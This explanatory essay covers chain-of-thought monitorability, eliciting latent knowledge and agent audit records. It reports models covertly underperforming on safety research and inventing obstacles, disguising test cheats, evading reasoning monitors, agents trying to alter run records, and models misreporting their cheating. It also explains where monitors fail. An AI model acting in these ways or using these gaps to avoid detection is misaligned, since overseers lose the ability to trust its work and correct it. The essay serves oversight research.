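OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the warning in September 2026. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The comparison uses chains of similar length because shorter ones are easier to control and Astra tends to write less. In its own pre-release test, UK AISI measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, though Astra's control weakened considerably over long stretches of reasoning.

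One instruction was to alternate capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem about decaying particles. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether to follow the instruction, and did not follow it. Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of words. Astra wrote the whole calculation in alternating letters. All three got the right answer. Another instruction was to think about anything except the question, which was about the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

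In the second example, Astra could both control its text and do without it, since recalling a name takes little or no written reasoning. A model that doesn't need the text for a task can fill that text with anything.

OpenAI also ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which had found no material loss of monitorability over two earlier training runs. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or nearly so. Much of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

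Length doesn't explain every monitoring failure. In one set of health questions, the researchers added a patient's opinion, and Astra's answers shifted towards it. Its reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to the opinion, so the monitor couldn't detect the influence even when the reasoning was long. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. In short chains of thought about impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

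GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors in tests. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better still on some tests, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. UK AISI found a similar rise across recent models.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could carry out long reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else, which is what the argument about layers predicts. The researchers asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while it worked on software, choosing problems that it needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time.

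OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Mills (2026) concluded from these changes, in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor.

The two changes are hard to separate when the evidence of safety comes from a monitor. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehave in 100 runs, and the monitor catches 90 of Sol's but only 45 of Astra's. The monitor flags half as many runs for Astra, even though Astra misbehaves just as often. OpenAI has some evidence against this explanation, since monitors given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. But monitors given everything, as OpenAI's production system is, generally did worse on Astra.

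Deployers may see even less of a model's reasoning. UK AISI noted that summaries of Astra's reasoning were often missing from the interface customers use, with up to 80% absent in long simulated hacking tasks. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour with a summary and none without one would catch 18% overall if 80% of summaries were missing.

### Hard problems with no written working

Researchers can measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out by making it answer immediately. UK AISI's test uses mathematics competition problems, each with an estimate of how long a strong student would need to solve it. The model's time horizon is the estimated student time at which it solves half of the problems.

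Before Astra, progress on such measures was steady. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 sets of tasks from different fields. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of roughly three minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every year since 2019. UK AISI's first estimate for Astra was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken

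log₂(30.9 / 3.6) ≈ 3.1 years

Redwood's tasks aren't the same as UK AISI's, so this is only a rough guide to how unusual the jump was. UK AISI also warned that Astra's figure might be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data. In its own tests, though, OpenAI found a large increase in what Astra could do without reasoning text, including on tasks where it had to give a number immediately and couldn't put its working elsewhere.

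A network may be able to do in one pass what takes a student half an hour, because the student's time doesn't measure the number of dependent steps. The student may spend 25 minutes looking for the right idea and five using it. A model that recognises the idea immediately, or tries several in parallel, may need few dependent steps.

As models become able to do more of their thinking in activations rather than in text, monitors lose information. Redwood Research also warns that a model that thinks more in this way might move away from human patterns of thought, which would make it harder to understand and perhaps more likely to scheme.

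### Recurrent depth and the dispute over Astra

A developer can increase unwritten reasoning deliberately by giving a model recurrent depth. The activations that leave a block of layers then go back to the start of the same block, and the model repeats this several times before it writes anything. If there are *P* layers before the block, *B* layers in it and *Q* after it, and the model runs the block *r* times, then the number of layers it applies in sequence is

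P + rB + Q

Suppose a model has 20 layers before the looped block, 60 in it and 20 after. Without looping, it applies 100 layers per token, so a task of 1,000 dependent steps needs at least ten passes, with nine tokens written between them. With five loops, it applies 20 + 300 + 20 = 340 layers per token, and the minimum falls to three passes and two tokens. With 16 loops, it applies 1,000 layers and doesn't have to write any intermediate tokens.

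The looped model has no more weights than the original, although each token requires more computing. It also carries all its activations from one loop to the next, which preserves far more information than a single written token. This helps developers who want a capable model, but steps that used to leave a trace in the text no longer do, and operators could recover them only with tools for reading activations. By the rough formula of Sheffield and colleagues, 340 layers would give a depth of about 29,000, well above 17,000, which no open model reasoning in text had exceeded.

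OpenAI's release of Astra alarmed several safety researchers, as well as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the argument between Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the news site Forkast, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that scaling up this kind of opaque recurrence could make it impossible to monitor models through their written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a close reading of Astra's system card, says there is a "very high" chance that within a year developers will no longer be able to use written reasoning as they do now.

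Some of the worry came from people who knew OpenAI's work well. Forkast names Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote both the reassuring March study and the 2025 paper that made the case for monitoring. In the 2025 paper, which Pachocki also signed, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report how monitorable their models are, and OpenAI did report the decline in Astra's monitorability.

Pachocki replied that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's and that other causes matter more. Suppose, for simplicity, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra would then apply at most 199 in sequence, so a task of 1,000 dependent steps would need six passes and at least five written tokens, compared with nine for GPT-4. Operators would have less reasoning to read, but the model still couldn't finish the task without writing some of it down. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Redwood estimates that the time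 horizon without written reasoning grew about eightfold in the three years since. If Pachocki's figure is right, depth alone probably can't explain that much growth.

The figure compares Astra with a much older model, so it doesn't show how much depth contributed to the sudden jump from Sol to Astra. It also doesn't address Shlegeris's warning about what happens if developers keep adding loops. Doubling the depth once may be tolerable, but a developer that finds it profitable could do it again, and each doubling halves the number of tokens a model must write during a long calculation.

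Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) described the other causes in *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to train many of these interactions, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate and ungraded. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) makes them much smarter before they write a word. Pachocki concludes that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading the reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

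This reply is not very reassuring. If looping were the main cause, developers could stop using it, or governments could limit it. Better pretraining is much harder to give up because it is one of the main ways models improve.

### OpenAI's study of the causes

On November 10, OpenAI published a fuller investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues. They studied four possible influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote. They measured monitorability indirectly, through what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control its reasoning. Both measures are imperfect because a model could be strong on both and still write openly about everything it does.

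Better pretraining and some changes in architecture increased what models could do without writing. The researchers measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text of *N* tokens the probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower that number. Low perplexity and silent reasoning might go together because training to predict text rewards some silent calculation. For example, some training text contains "17 × 24 = 408" without the working, and to predict "408" well, the model has to do the multiplication in its activations. A developer would have difficulty removing this incentive without making the model worse at prediction.

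Reinforcement learning and text written by models, by contrast, could increase control over the reasoning. In OLMo-3-7B, more reinforcement learning had reduced that control. The system card had already reported that Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of previous models. The two results needn't contradict each other, since OLMo was a small model trained only on mathematics. But they show that a developer can't assume a trend in one model will hold for the next.

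The most obvious cause would be grading the reasoning itself. OpenAI had earlier done this by accident with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5, but it was fairly confident that Astra had faced no significant pressure of this kind. So a developer can follow the rule against grading the reasoning and still end up with a model that controls its reasoning.

The November study also helps with the dispute over architecture, because it found that some architectural changes increase a model's ability to reason without text. In September, OpenAI was quite confident that architectural changes had not caused the extra increase in Astra's *control*, but that left open whether they had increased its ability to reason without text. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were therefore right that architecture matters for unwritten reasoning, and Pachocki was right that it's one cause among several.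 The published summary doesn't break down Astra's jump by cause.

Wang, Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Their company has relied mainly on this kind of monitoring, so their conclusion is strong evidence that monitorability will fall, though it doesn't show how fast or how far.

### Underperformance without a visible decision

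Astra's system card warned that actions alone seldom show whether a model has deliberately done badly at safety research. OpenAI expected the chain of thought to help with this, but two months later it reported a real case in which the chain of thought mostly did not help.

According to OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), employees had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. The company then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other. Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's reasoning mostly contained no decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

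The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. An operator can respond to a refusal by explaining the purpose of the work or giving it to someone else. Secretly doing poor work is more harmful, because a research team may trust the result and abandon an idea that would have worked.

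There are at least two possible explanations for why no decision to do worse appears in Astra's written reasoning. Astra may have made the decision without writing it down, which would be easy because doing a task badly takes no long calculation. Or it may have made no decision in any ordinary sense, and only learned to put less effort into a certain kind of work, much as a person may procrastinate over a task they dislike without deciding to. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but didn't find the exact cause. In either case, an operator's monitor would have no incriminating sentence to find.

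OpenAI could establish the pattern by comparing many tasks, but a single transcript would have shown very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% with the usual statistical test, researchers need about 490 graded items under each description, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. They also have to suspect the right difference before they can test for it, and here the employees' observations gave them a reason to look.

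### The UK AI Security Institute's December report

The decline affects more than one model and more than one developer. On December 2, 2026, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In May, they had only forecast the weakening.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the main figures. Its headline compares solving problems without written working to mental arithmetic. Astra solved competition problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take more than about six minutes. Both times are estimates, as they were in September, and both are higher than the institute's first figures for Astra and Sol. The ratio between them is slightly smaller than before, but still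 more than six to one.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had great difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. Operators would most like to know how often models leave things out unprompted in ordinary use, but the report gives no figure for this.

According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. In one of UK AISI's tests, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This remark was useful because it gave the evaluators reason not to trust the rest of the reasoning. It also suggests that the model may write with readers in mind. The decline at Google makes it less likely that the cause is something peculiar to Astra. It fits better with Pachocki's view that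 general progress in training is an important cause, though Google could also have changed its architecture.

But the reasoning of OpenAI's agents remained transparent when they tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning. UK AISI still considers monitoring a core method of stopping an agent before it causes harm. Monitoring works best where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out.

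The limits measured so far all depend on length. Models lose control of their text over long stretches, they can't yet hide long calculations, and Astra's monitorability mostly recovers when it writes more. The reasoning behind a long and complicated plan will therefore probably stay at least partly readable for some time, unless developers add a great deal of recurrent depth. But operators can no longer count on seeing short decisions in the text, and models are becoming able to do longer reasoning without writing it down. In the summer of 2026, a problem that takes a student 20 minutes was too hard for any model to solve without written reasoning, but by the autumn at least one model could do it. The institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

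### What developers could do about it

Developers can already help keep reasoning readable by using more compute for longer reasoning, or by accepting somewhat lower performance to limit the number of loops in a model's architecture. They can also train directly for monitorability, as the experiments on GPT-OSS-120B did with some success. This risks teaching a model to produce text that satisfies a monitor without revealing more. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that avoid this and investigating whether it can reverse the increase in control in future models.

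Pachocki also hopes to train monitors that have direct access to a network's activations as well as its written reasoning. Such a monitor could in principle detect silent reasoning that leaves no text. But people could not read the evidence of that silent reasoning for themselves to check whether the monitor is right, and being able to do so is what made written reasoning attractive. Another possibility is to train models to confess, that is, to report honestly on their own conduct after a task.

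None of these can yet replace what the text used to provide. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses beyond an unspecified limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general, and has called on developers to slow down voluntarily until they agree on safety standards.

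## Can people understand what a more capable system knows?

An operator who can't follow a system's reasoning could still ask it about the facts that matter. Similarly, a homeowner wants to know whether a burglar took the jewels, even if nobody can explain how the burglar got past the alarm. But it is difficult to train a system to answer honestly when its trainers don't know the answer.

### The diamond and the camera

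Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's defences. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, and carries them out.

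Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video. The system might choose actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict the reassuring video correctly, but people watching the video see no sign of the swap.

An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on simple cases, where people know what happened, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

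- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. After a hidden swap, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel 2% of the training cases because they consistently miss one kind of fake, a perfect direct translator scores 98% and a perfect human simulator scores 100%, so training favours the simulator.

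Christiano and colleagues consider several repairs. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer and loses points. However, a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 flaws gets full marks, even though it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person knows.

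Another repair is to have AI assistants teach people until those people understand everything the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues object that there is no guarantee this knowledge can be turned into arguments with about as much computation as the predictor's training took. In their example, a network that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. A developer that insisted on the explanations could fall behind its competitors.

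These arguments are about the worst case, so Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, even if it is likely to succeed. They also find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already computes what is happening in the scene. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year.

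### Reading knowledge from activations

Researchers have since shown that a model's activations can contain a right answer when its output is wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding such answers without being given the correct ones. The method searches for a direction in the activations that scores statements in a logically consistent way. If the direction gives "the code works" a score of 0.8, for example, it should give "the code does not work" a score of about 0.2. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the direction it found was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models outright. It also remained accurate when prompts pushed the models towards wrong answers.

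This rule can't distinguish between the two reporters in the vault. A person's beliefs about the code will usually satisfy it too, so a direction that represents what people would believe could also pass.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They used linear probes to look for the right answers and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. If the two contexts scored 0.90 and 0.50, for example, recovering 75% of the difference would give 0.80.

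So the models mostly kept the right answer in a readable form while they wrote the wrong one. But the researchers had planted the errors and also knew the answers to the harder questions. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes can generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, and the main challenge is finding patterns that still hold where people can't check the answers.

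*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a formal version of the argument about the vault. It calls an answer truthful if the answer is correct, and honest if the system considers that answer the most probable. Evaluators can reward only the answers they believe. If evaluators make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible will imitate them, as the human simulator does. If evaluators would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an imitator.

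The theorem doesn't give a probability for that second outcome. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour and has no preference among equally capable systems. Developers could try to avoid its conclusion by using evidence from activations to reward honest systems, but that risks teaching a system to evade the tools that read its activations. The theorem also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. A system whose concepts have no human equivalent would be even harder to question, because the person asking might not understand an honest answer.

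### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess has provided the closest direct test of whether people can learn such concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked.

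Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, *z⁺*, with those along worse ones, *z⁻*. They looked for a direction *v* such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, while keeping most of the numbers in *v* at zero. Such a direction represents something that the preferred plan has more of than the rejected plans. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

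Few of these directions were useful for teaching. The researchers kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not yet know but could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for those concepts consistently better than human games did. At these rates, about 175 of 10,000 candidates would pass both filters.

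Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the lessons. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Without being told what the concepts were, each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the lines AlphaZero chose for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

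| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where Black would want to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour's only immediate effect is to make Black's pawn advance one square, but that weakens the protection around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster missed the idea but understood it after seeing AlphaZero's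 analysis, and called the move "clever".

The experiment was small and had no comparison group that studied other strong moves, so some of the improvement may have come from players becoming generally more willing to look for strange ideas. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but expect it to matter less for players who look for such ideas all the time. The players may also have learned more than their scores show, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

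The grandmasters learned from examples because the method doesn't describe concepts in words. When the researchers tried to describe one, they wrote about exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and placing one's own pieces better, which sounds like ordinary chess advice. The researchers suspect that a truly new concept may need a new word.

Yampolskiy predicts that some of a superintelligent system's concepts will be beyond any human being. The chess results show that the best human experts can learn some knowledge from outside human experience. They don't show how much, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another version of AlphaZero. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles. If their job had been to approve AlphaZero's moves, they would often have been unable to tell a brilliant move from a mistake, and few operators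 will have experts of that calibre on staff.

### Proofs that few people understand

In mathematics, people can already be certain of results they don't understand, such as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. It used to be a good proxy because people needed new ideas to solve a famous problem. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI solutions often appear before anyone has written them up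 properly or isolated the new ideas.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups took several decades to prove and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may likewise "take a village" to interpret what an AI system produces. The precedent is good only up to a point, because each part of the classification had an author who could answer questions about it, and an AI proof may have no such person for any of its parts.

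STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to its 2027 conference to include a video in which a human author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools let people make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or the field, so they might be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes and allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk alone.

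The number of submissions limits what this rule can do. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each, but STOC lists 1,665 for 2027. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, and reviewers don't have to watch them. Authors may also use AI to prepare their slides. A fluent talk is some evidence that the speaker understands the work, but live questions would be a better test.

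### What an operator needs to know about a plan

A person can rely on a theorem without following its proof if they understand the statement and know that a trustworthy program has checked the proof. Someone who skips the statement could still go wrong, because the program will also accept a correct proof of something trivial. Verification can only settle a question that somebody has already stated exactly, while a person who understands a result can also notice questions that nobody thought to ask.

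No single statement covers everything people care about in a plan of action. Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers proposes 400 commands to cut costs by 20%. One program checks that the predicted bill falls by 20%, and another checks that every service still responds. One of the commands deletes all backups more than a month old. The plan passes both checks because nobody listed old backups among the things to protect. An engineer who understood the plan might have objected immediately.

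The engineer could do this without understanding all 400 commands or being able to invent the plan. An operator mainly needs to know which consequences people would object to, including those that no checklist mentions. In the vault, it's enough to learn that the diamond is gone, without learning how the thief fooled the camera. An honest reporter could meet this need by answering a broad question about whether the plan would do anything its operators would want to prevent, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a reporter is honest.

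How much an operator needs to understand depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Verification may be enough for a change that the company can test on one server and reverse in a minute. Deleting the only copy of something requires a person who understands why the plan includes that step. Understanding also matters after approval, because conditions can change. A plan to remove spare servers may stop making sense if traffic doubles, and only someone who knows what the plan relied on will notice.

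### Using AI to explain AI

If people can't understand a system unaided, another AI system might help them. In a method called debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than either. Suppose a plan depends on a calculation of 1,024 steps, and one debater disputes the result. Its opponent must then give the value after step 512. If the debaters disagree about that value, the error lies in the first half of the calculation; otherwise it lies in the second. Ten rounds of halving leave a single disputed step, which the judge can check without following the other 1,023.

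Debate and several related proposals depend on breaking a hard question into pieces that a person can judge. This works better for a long calculation than for expert intuition. AlphaZero's network may evaluate a position in one pass, but the grandmasters had to make sense of that evaluation by playing through the likely continuations. Debaters could do the same, and in chess this often resolves the question. But when a plan affects the real world, the operator wants to know the outcome before anyone carries it out.

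Christiano and colleagues conclude that even if debate worked as well as its supporters hope, it would not solve the vault problem in the worst case, because the predictor might use knowledge that is much easier to learn than to explain. Two debaters with the same weights might also both overlook a point that the judge needs to hear.

Prover-verifier training is meant to make a strong model's work easier to check. Developers train the strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can recognise as correct. They also train the prover to write wrong solutions that look convincing, so that the verifier learns to spot them. Over successive rounds of training, correct solutions should become clearer because clearer solutions score higher.

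The verifier's error rate can be misleading when the prover gets many attempts. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of convincing but incorrect solutions. If the prover can't solve a problem but submits 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

An operator would therefore have to limit the number of attempts, or count the rejected ones as evidence against the solution that passes. A solution that is easy to check may also not show how the prover arrived at it. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, but an operator judging a plan may want to know why the agent prefers it to the alternatives.

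An operator could also have an AI agent examine the system and report back. In AuditBench, the examining agent found the planted secret in 58% of attempts with its most helpful tool. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would find the secret 93% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a secret that is hard to find once will usually be hard to find again.

The theoretical computer science conference STOC already lets reviewers use language models to check proofs and understand technical details in papers, but tells them to use these tools to "support, not replace, their judgment". A reviewer who can't follow a paper at all can't form much of a judgment for the tools to support.

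### Asking the system about itself

A system has direct access to its own activations, while an outside examiner has to reconstruct what the system knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses this advantage by training a second persona within a model to reveal what the model knows. It cites earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than other models could. Models also sometimes report their own misconduct when asked, as the Claude models did in Ghosh's coding experiments.

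Developers can try to strengthen this honesty by rewarding accurate reports, but they can grade a report only against the misconduct they know about. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 training runs and the graders detect it in 900. If the model admits to all 1,000, it will seem wrong in 100 cases and score 90%, whereas a model that admits only to what the graders can detect will score 100%. Training would then favour the second model, which is another form of the human simulator.

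Graders could avoid penalizing honest confessions by accepting every confession without question, but then they wouldn't penalize false ones either, and investigators would waste time on misconduct that never happened. A better remedy is to train on cases where the developers know the truth from a source that the model can't predict, such as a hidden record of its actions. This helps only with actions that leave a record. Developers have no independent record of what the model wants or whether it expects a plan to cause harm, so they can't check its reports about either.

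### Trusting the explainer

An operator who relies on an AI system's explanation needs a reason to trust that system. A second AI system could check the first, but then the operator needs a reason to trust the second. Suppose an explanation passes through five systems, each of which relays it accurately 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that it reaches the operator without error is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The errors might not be independent if the systems are copies of one model, because all five could distort the explanation in the same way.

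The chain doesn't have to go on forever, because some explanations can be tested without trusting whoever produced them. A proof that passes a computer's check is valid even if a dishonest system wrote it. Explanations of a network can be tested in a similar way if they make predictions. For example, anyone could test OpenAI's prediction about missing brackets by running the model. The result would be just as convincing, at least about the brackets, if an untrustworthy AI system had made the prediction.

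Other answers take longer to test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An operator could similarly ask a system questions that people can settle later with some effort, such as whether a program has a flaw that experts would find in a month of searching. If 300 such answers in a row were right, the operator could be 95% confident that the error rate on similar questions was below about 1%. This holds only if the operator chooses the questions at random and the system cannot tell which answers somebody will check.

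People have no independent way to check the answers to some of the most important questions, such as what a system would do once nobody could stop it. To trust an answer to one of these, an operator has to assume that honesty on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't. Even on questions whose answers people knew, Mallen and colleagues' probe recovered less of the truth when it moved from easy questions to harder ones.

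## Can operators tell what their agents did?

Nobody can yet check what a system would do once people could no longer stop it. Checking what an agent has already done is easier, provided that somebody kept records. In 2026, several organisations had to reconstruct what their agents had done after the agents acted against outsiders, and their experience shows which records help and where those records fall short.

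### What a run leaves behind

An agent can leave behind several sorts of record:

- tool calls
- outputs, meaning whatever the tools returned
- the reasoning that the model wrote along the way
- memory files, in which the agent saves notes for later sessions
- messages to other agents or to people

To reconstruct a run, the operator also needs the model's exact version and settings, its instructions, the state of the files at the start, and the time of every action. A model can read only so much text at once, so during long runs the software around an agent often replaces older text with a summary. Unless the operator keeps the text the model received at each step, nobody can tell whether an instruction such as "do not edit the tests" was still in that text when the agent edited a test.

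The text of a two-million-token run takes up about 8 megabytes. For a model with 100 layers and 8,192 16-bit numbers in each, the activations take up about 1.6 megabytes per token, or more than three terabytes for the whole run. A developer who keeps the weights and the exact text can recompute the activations later for the few moments that matter. Nobody can recompute the replies the agent received from websites, people and other agents, so the operator has to record them at the time.

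Memory can be harder to reconstruct than reasoning. Many agents store each note with a vector *v*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the notes whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the vector *q* of the current task:

similarity = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

If *q* is (0.6, 0.8), a note at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a note at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the agent receives the first. An operator can read the note but can't tell from the numbers why it counted as relevant. An update to the program that produces the vectors may also reorder all the scores. The log therefore has to include the notes the agent received at each step, as they were worded then. If a design stores only vectors, the operator has no text to read and needs the same tools as for activations.

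### From one edited test to ten thousand agents

Suppose the operator of the agent that edited a test has kept all of these records. The log contains a write to the test file at 14:02. The model's input at 14:01 includes a note from its memory, "expected values in this folder are often out of date", which the agent had saved a week earlier after a user corrected one such value. The operator has a likely explanation and can test it by rerunning the step 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the agent edits the test 40 times with the note and 5 times without it, the note was a large part of the cause.

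Asking the agent would be quicker, but its answer may be wrong. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which every model sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half of the time. The Claude models in Ghosh's coding experiments were much more candid, so an operator can't assume that candour on one kind of task carries over to another. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning about the particular action that counted as cheating, because it decides how much to write at each step.

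It is harder to tell what agents did when many of them share a task. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If each wrote only 500 words an hour, they produced 440 million words, which would take one person about 15 working years to read. An operator who wants to know whether any of them used a forbidden source has to search the records with a program, and will find only what the program can detect.

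Delegation also makes agents' actions harder to trace. If each agent passes work to ten others, an instruction reaches 10,000 agents in four steps, and every agent may reword it. An operator who wants to know where a bad idea started has to follow the messages back one by one, and one missing message can end the search.

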